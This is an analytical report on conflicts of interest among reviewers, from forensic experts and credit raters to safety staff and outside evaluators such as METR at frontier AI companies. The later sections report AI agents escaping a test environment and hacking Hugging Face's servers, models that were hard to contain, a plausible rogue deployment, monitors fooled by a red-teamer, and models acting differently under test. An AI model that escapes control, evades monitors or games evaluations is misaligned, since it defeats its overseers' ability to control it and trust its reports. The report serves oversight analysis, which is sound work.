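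Short gives the gaps between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. On the PCL-R, they ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. On the other tool, the Static-99R, which mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions, the gaps were 0.14 to 0.42 and not statistically significant.

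Nobody told these experts to reach a particular score, and their fee was the same whatever they concluded. Some may have hoped for more work from the lawyer, so the result doesn't rule out self-interest. But they also seemed unaware of their own bias. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to it, experts tended to name people unlike themselves, with those in the public sector blaming private practitioners. "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun, right?" Murrie told Pacific Standard. An employer who wants favourable reviews may therefore not need to threaten reviewers, and asking them whether they feel pressure, as Boeing did, could miss part of the bias.

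The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It also can't separate the effect of being hired by one side from the effect of the lawyer's talk, since hearing one side's view of a case might influence someone who worked for neither. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that some of the experts showed no bias.

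Lawyers' choices probably add to the bias in real trials. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. Random assignment would remove this selection, but it wouldn't stop an expert from favouring a side after joining it.

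### Attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments have had mixed results. Short describes a 2016 study in which 25 expert witnesses judged a police interview with a child, and those told they worked for the prosecution made more comments that favoured the prosecution. In her own experiment, 82 people judged how coercive a police interrogation had been, and they tended to agree with the side whose material they had read. She then recruited 38 more people and told some of them about an expert witness's duties, such as being fair and impartial. This information didn't reduce the bias, although with so few people she could only have detected a large effect.

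Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, included the neutral group that the original experiment lacked. They told 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and asked them to rate the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse from 0 to 100. The average ratings were about 20 for the defence, 27 for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for the court, but the differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants working for the defence picked out more evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, a difference that was only just significant. A structured method for weighing competing explanations made no clear difference.

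This is weak evidence against the original finding. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for 206 participants. More than half of those who took part were students, and participants earned €5 or €7 for an online task. Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier experiments that used the same materials, only one of which produced the bias. It seems likely that working for a side can bias expert judgement, but the size of the effect probably depends on the task, the reviewer and how closely the two sides work together.

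### Credit ratings and who pays for them

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came only in bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating. A general change in S&P's standards would be hard to reconcile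 with that pattern. Still, S&P chose when to switch, so this wasn't a randomised experiment.

More generous ratings may be more accurate if the earlier ones were too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, possibly because a company shares more information with an agency it has hired. Both studies could be right, since an agency can become more accurate overall while favouring its best customers.

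Having investors pay for ratings does not remove the conflict either, because an investor who already owns a bond would rather not see it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings favour the paying investor's position, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who might notice the bias.

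The reviewer's job within an agency seems to matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of one agency's ratings of complex mortgage-type securities. The team that monitored existing ratings, which had no customers to win, was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business.

### Vehicle inspections and competition

Drivers in many places choose the garage that tests their car's emissions, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which suggests why they might be lenient. The study was observational, so part of the difference could come from the kinds of cars and drivers in places with many garages.

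Competition among reviewers doesn't make them independent if the people under review can choose between them. It may even make them less independent, because a lenient reviewer becomes easier to find. Duflo and colleagues note that having only a few auditors in a market can give each one a stronger reason to protect its reputation, but that this hasn't been enough to keep American auditing reliable without regulation.

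### Time for each case

None of these studies measured the effect of giving reviewers less time, so they don't show how much haste alone reduces accuracy. The closest evidence is from Gujarat, where a higher fee covered the cost of taking real samples, but the fee was introduced together with other changes.

Promotion also brings more experience and less supervision, so time wasn't the only thing that changed. But experience ought to make examiners better at finding reasons to refuse, which makes the higher grant rate more striking. The result also fits the complaint of Debby Day, the former Cigna doctor, that a quota favours whichever decision is quickest. A patent examiner's quickest decision is usually to grant, whereas Day's was to sign a denial that a nurse had already drafted.

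### What carries over to reviewers of AI

The Gujarat results apply most directly to people who check many similar AI decisions, such as insurance claims or reported posts. The files remain after the first review, so someone who doesn't work for the company can recheck a random sample. Facebook's contractors rechecked moderators' decisions at random, but their auditors weren't independent in the way Gujarat's engineering colleges were.

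It is harder to back-check a judgement that a frontier model is safe to release. The colleges could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. An outside team can check part of a safety evaluation in a similar way, by rerunning a test on the same version of the model to see whether it gives the same dangerous answer. But a test may find nothing simply because the testers didn't try hard enough, or because the model recognised the test and behaved differently. Two competent people can also see identical results and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, in which case paying them for accuracy would mean paying them to agree with somebody else's opinion.

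The forensic experiment is more worrying for judgements like these, because the bias was larger on the PCL-R, which relies on the expert's impressions, than on the more factual Static-99R. If that holds more widely, a reviewer's employer will matter most in the decisions that are hardest to back-check. One experiment with two tools isn't enough to establish this, but it is a good reason not to rely on back-checks alone when deciding whether a model is safe.

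Random assignment also works best when there are many qualified reviewers. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and an audit took only about three one-day visits a year. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they need time to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year where getting to know a client takes a long time, although that would also give the auditor and client more time to become close.

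The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator was already willing to cut off their electricity. A more honest report on an AI model would probably have less effect if nobody had the power to delay the model's release.

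## Safety staff at OpenAI and other frontier AI companies

At the leading AI companies, employees run most of the safety tests, but executives decide whether the results should delay a release. Many of these employees took the job because they worry about the technology, and they see a model before most outsiders do. They also depend on the company for their salary, shares and access to the models.

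### From tests to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead there: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one that reaches "Critical" creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026. Under the version of April 2025, a review goes roughly like this:

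1. Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to estimate what an attacker could get out of it.
2. They summarise the results in a Capabilities Report.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, such as laboratory studies or an outside evaluation.
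4. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains.
5. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the protections further or strengthening them.
6. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
7. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

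Interpreting OpenAI's test results takes a lot of judgement. The company treats them as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Its advisory group also weighs how reliable each test was. A lenient reading of a borderline result would therefore be hard to tell from an honest one, as in hospital peer review.

OpenAI may relax its own safety requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must stay more protective than the rival.

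### Who can delay a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a delay but can't impose one. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The chief executive or delegate can also decide without consulting the group.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" the decision on whether to release a model. The company had appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. If the two decided to go ahead, they had to send their reasons and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release. Anthropic set up the Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, and the Trust's members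 own no shares in the company. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short and adding regular public risk reports.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a company governance body must find it adequate before general release. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this review as part of a broader risk assessment. In April 2026, the company added a tier of "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Its framework is less clear than OpenAI's about who can overrule a council, but Google's senior executives presumably can, since Google owns DeepMind.

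| Company | Who can recommend or require a delay | Who makes the decision | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (recommend) | Chief executive or delegate | Board, through its safety committee |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Responsible Scaling Officer (require, jointly with the chief executive) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, under its general authority |
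| Google DeepMind | Governance councils (require) | Governance councils | Not specified, presumably Google's executives |

The people who run the tests cannot stop a release themselves at any of the three companies. OpenAI's board committee comes closest to an independent check, because its powers rest partly on agreements made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, writes that the committee can halt a release and that directors making safety decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

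The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it had formally requested delays to model releases twice. He said its requests for more information had also held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that an AI company's board can slow a release, although Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the delays happened.

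The committee also has weaknesses. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. It belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the business, but as of September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The nonprofit owns a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion. The legal duty to consider only the mission is supposed to keep that potential loss from influencing the decision.

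### The pause over Astra

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. It had not yet specified any when it announced in August 2026 that a model called Astra might have reached that level in hacking. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new framework.

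Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally rated Astra as Critical and said that this required stronger safeguards. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising these protections when it should have had a published standard ready. That criticism seems right, since the framework was meant to be updated before any model reached that level. But the company did stop expensive work for safety reasons. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what the advisory group recommended at each step, so outsiders can't tell whether executives followed its advice or overruled it.

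In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet California's SB 53 and a European code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It matters more legally than the older framework, since breaking it can lead to penalties under SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework leaves out several of the older one's promises, including the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases externally.

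In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said, in a statement quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that it had leads for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. Both accounts describe a similar arrangement, in which senior staff are responsible for separate risks. The leads' independence depends more on their place in the company than on the team's name, and they still report to a manager whom OpenAI can replace.

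### Salary, shares and deadlines

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. The Wall Street Journal reported around the same time that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Employees therefore have a lot of money at stake, but these figures don't show that anyone's pay depends on finding a model safe. The leading companies don't appear to publish how they set bonuses for safety staff.

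How the shares affect a reviewer's decisions is a matter of inference. Suppose a reviewer holds $3 million in shares and would lose half of them if she left now. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, it would cost her $30,000. Dismissal would cost her $1.5 million, so a 2% chance of dismissal would cost her as much, on average, as the delay. For somebody in her position, job security probably matters more than the share price, especially since a serious accident could also make the shares worth less.

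Shares can also give a company power over people who have already left. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from their promises. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised not to use such agreements in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

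Newspapers have also reported tight testing deadlines. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had completed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model in one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but said it hadn't cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 two years earlier had six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

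That reply is plausible for tests that software can run and score. It is less convincing for finding new kinds of misuse, because people need time to try things. But both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a count of dangerous abilities that testers missed for lack of time.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate. METR published its findings in late August, but OpenAI had set the terms of the investigation and limited the data to one week, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) that cites the New York Times.

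About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. Each has given a separate account.

Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

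Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had granted her that access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it but the department didn't.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak and Wang, by contrast, also described what the company had told them.

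On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, names the recipients as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. The three denied giving a news site information about whether OpenAI could still monitor Astra's reasoning, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

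Most of the letter's requests concern OpenAI's future conduct. The three asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. They also feared that its statements about them were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

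### OpenAI's case and what it hasn't disclosed

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

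Strict information rules can be reasonable, because people who investigate a security failure may learn about weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed yet, and a careless disclosure could help an attacker. An employee who sincerely cares about safety can still break those rules. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish evidence about former staff.

Later events partly support OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names METR as one of four organisations providing embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. The three had feared that their dismissals would end METR's work at OpenAI, but they didn't. Public attention may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop METR, so this doesn't settle why it dismissed them.

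OpenAI hasn't disclosed which documents or messages broke its rules, who received them, or whether any harm resulted. It also hasn't explained how its public statement fits with Korbak's claim about METR. The public doesn't know whether the board's safety committee reviewed the dismissals, or how the company treats other employees who break the same rules.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking because he had shared a planning document on safety with outside researchers, an account thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. KFGO, an American radio station, recounts a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

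These cases would worry a current employee whatever the real reasons for the dismissals. But they are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes objections, because disputed dismissals of safety staff attract far more press coverage than other dismissals. Many safety employees must have raised objections and kept their jobs, and nobody outside the company knows how many.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. Contractors and most other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

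A company may not punish these employees for reporting that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or for reporting a violation of the Act. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Employees must report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem.

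Because managers are on that list, the law can protect an evaluator who objects during an ordinary release review. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with their directors at least quarterly. If a dismissed employee sues and proves that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

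SB 53 does not include outside evaluators or journalists among the people to whom staff can make protected reports. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for how he communicated with METR, the Act would probably not protect those conversations alone, though it might protect any warnings he gave his managers. It also protects only the person who objects, so executives can still overrule the objection and release the model. The Act sets no rules on pay, shares or testing time.

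### Doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, Axios reported that doubts about safety had spread well beyond a few dismissed researchers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

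Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Several said executives no longer grasped how severe the dangers are. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

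Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but few compared with the companies' thousands of employees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Mills's account is good evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies, but it doesn't show that executives have overruled a review, because she doesn't describe a release that went ahead over the objections of the staff who had tested the model.

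Leaders have voiced some of the same worries. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making models behave as intended, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. When leaders say such things, an employee may find it easier to raise a general concern than a medical director at Cigna would. Asking to delay a particular model just before its launch could still be much harder.

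Anthropic's reply also points to a gap in reviews that focus on release. A company can use a model internally for months, for example to write code or do research, before releasing it. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some internal systems. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would give safety staff an earlier say, when less money depends on a launch date, but executives would still have to be willing to stop the training.

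### The case for insiders

Employees have advantages that an outside reviewer would struggle to match. They know how the company trained the model, can test unfinished versions and can react within hours when something goes wrong. Outsiders often need employees' help. METR's investigators worked with Korbak as their technical contact, so pressure on someone in his position can also limit what an independent investigator learns.

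Many safety staff also care more about the outcome than ordinary employees do. In the earlier model of the reviewer's choice, this raises m, the reviewer's loss from a missed error, so these staff are willing to object on weaker evidence. Their skills are in demand, so they can probably find other well-paid work, which lowers k, the reviewer's loss from objecting. But only a few companies have frontier models to study, and a researcher who loses access to those models may lose the work that mattered most to them.

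If the most worried employees resign or lose their posts, the remaining safety staff will on average trust the company more or be more willing to compromise. A former senior employee quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said that Aleksander Mądry, who led the Preparedness team until OpenAI reassigned him in 2024, had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is one person's opinion, but it illustrates that expertise does little good without authority. Several of Boeing's delegated engineers, who also knew their product well, noticed problems with its flight-control software but failed to stop it.

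Insiders are probably the best people to find a problem early, and their dependence on the company matters most once they have found one. If so, a company gains little by replacing them with less knowledgeable outsiders, and more by making it harder for managers to dismiss them or keep their findings from the board.

### Evidence that dependence changed a decision

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that an employee's fear of losing a job or shares changed the outcome of a frontier model's release review. Some events that might suggest this would be weak evidence for it. A harmful incident after a release could result from an honest mistake. A resignation shows that somebody disagreed, but the company may still have been right. A long run of reviews without an objection could mean that the models were safe.

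Dated drafts would be far more informative. Suppose evaluators wrote that a model had crossed the High threshold, but someone changed this to below the threshold before the report reached the Safety Advisory Group, without any new test results. Pressure would then be a likely explanation, particularly if a manager had asked for the change and the launch date was near. Messages could also show that a tester dropped a planned experiment for lack of time.

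A company could also ask outsiders to reassess old cases. It might give the test results from ten past models, without the original conclusions, to qualified people who have never worked there and own no shares in it. If they consistently judged the models more dangerous than the staff had, either the staff were lenient or the outsiders lacked useful knowledge. Former employees who have sold their shares could help show which explanation is right, although some may have left on bad terms. Ten models would reveal only a large difference.

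The most useful comparison for the OpenAI dismissals would be with employees who shared equally sensitive material for other reasons, such as closing a sale or recruiting a researcher. OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker if it only warned those employees. If it dismissed them too, Korbak, Balesni and Wang may have lost their jobs for the reason the company gave.

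## Outside evaluators of frontier models and their dependence on the companies

An outside evaluator gets no salary or shares from the AI company whose models it tests, and that company's executives can't fire its staff. But the company owns the unreleased models and the records of what they did, so the evaluator needs its permission to examine either.

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, takes no fees from AI companies, so any pressure on it must come from something other than payment. It also publishes unusually frank accounts of the terms it works under.

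### Who funds METR

METR studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, and it relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant, about $17 million according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), came through a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. Other donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

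Raising money has become easier for METR. In late 2025, its *Progress Report* (2025) asked donors for around $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. By August 2026, according to METR's *Updates* page, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, many of whom own shares that could lose value after a bad report. It does accept model access and free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for a model's use. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

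Most of METR's assessments need a company's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least a dozen partnerships on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. METR was able to assess the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement because anyone can download them.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its first assessment of whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily, under agreements that the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate.

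According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, told it how they used them, and privately reported incidents to it. METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

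This conclusion depended partly on what the companies told METR. METR thought that monitoring a model's written reasoning would probably work, partly because the companies said they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR also knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The lack of known cases is reassuring only if the companies would have noticed and reported any that occurred.

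METR could check some things for itself. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The result was better for Anthropic than it sounds, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately, and an AI model's written reasoning would often give it away similarly.

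### The Hugging Face investigation

On 28 July 2026, METR published a list of questions that outsiders should answer after AI agents misbehave. The next day it agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face. Six of them closely matched METR's own list, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That was a fair question, since the test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The answer could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI's model to the test.

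The agreement left out three topics from METR's list: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the final week. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but METR couldn't investigate either.

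Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The original plan was for two days, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a far more complete set, though it had no obligation to do so.

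About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model that METR couldn't use. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too. METR also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems. It could neither run every model involved nor search the training data for similar incidents. The Decoder reports that METR considers both necessary for a thorough investigation.

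OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations of the models' reasoning in METR's private version, and cut some details of how it had trained the unreleased model. METR added a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

METR's staff knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. In a footnote, METR writes that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, so the effect may have been mostly on tone and emphasis. Still, the footnote is direct evidence that the hope of future access can affect an evaluator that refuses fees.

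### What METR needs from the companies

METR used about $400,000 in free credits during the investigation. It could have paid for them itself, since its donors had recently committed $71 million. But money could not have bought the transcripts, or the OpenAI researchers' explanations of how the company had assembled them. In the earlier model of the reviewer's choice, METR's loss from objecting, k, is small in money but could be large in lost access, because much of its work would stop if the leading companies no longer gave it access.

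OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could work. It raised the limit on METR's use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which made it much easier to analyse so much data in six days. A company that wanted a shallower investigation could have left the limit unchanged.

Publication can also depend on the company. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement before the model's release in June. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text, which gave OpenAI a veto even if it never used it.

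METR was more open about changes to one of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, publishing both the original and the updated version with an appendix explaining how they differed (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from Anthropic's public report. Readers have to trust METR about those passages because they can't read them.

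### Paid evaluators and the UK institute

Some evaluators do take fees. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had paid private consultants for some outside testing, but that the payment never depended on what they found. This rules out a bonus for a clean result, but the consultants still have an interest in getting another contract, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did while factories chose them. A paid evaluator that objects risks losing both income and access, whereas METR risks losing only access.

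The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, so it doesn't need fees or donations. In 2025, OpenAI gave it early versions of the o3 model and its safeguards to test the model's hacking, chemical, biological and autonomous abilities. Despite its government funding, the institute relied on OpenAI to grant this early access. The institute also funds METR, so the two organizations' assessments aren't entirely independent of each other.

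### Few evaluators and the pay gap

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR when they began bringing in embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

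METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. A team of that size at each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, almost all of METR's technical staff. The shortage of evaluators also gives METR some bargaining power, because a company that dropped it would have trouble finding an equally experienced replacement.

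Recruiting is hard for outside evaluators because the companies want the same people. METR promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs on its *Careers* page, so most of the pay gap is probably in shares, which a nonprofit can't offer. Some people accept the difference, including an economist METR hired from OpenAI and an employee who recently left Anthropic to join it.

Outside evaluators that hire from the labs get people who know how the models work, but those people may still own shares in their former employer. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Complete operational independence is difficult to achieve, since an embedded evaluator works with the company's models, data and computers.

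### The evaluators' own rules

METR's staff helped write AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. The standard should make it harder for a company to play evaluators off against each other, because they can all ask for the same minimum terms. METR used it in its Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio and Transluce have also begun to adopt it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, set out five conditions in an open letter on 18 September 2026. More than 100 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators. The table compares the conditions in the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) with the Hugging Face investigation, which METR finished a few weeks before the letter.

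| Condition | What it is meant to prevent | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no reward depends on the findings | An evaluator that profits from a clean result | METR took no fee, but worried about future invitations |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to share their disagreements | A company relying on one sympathetic evaluator | METR and Redwood staff worked as one team |
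| Public methods and findings, direct contact with the board, and narrow, time-limited redactions | A company veto over publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms |
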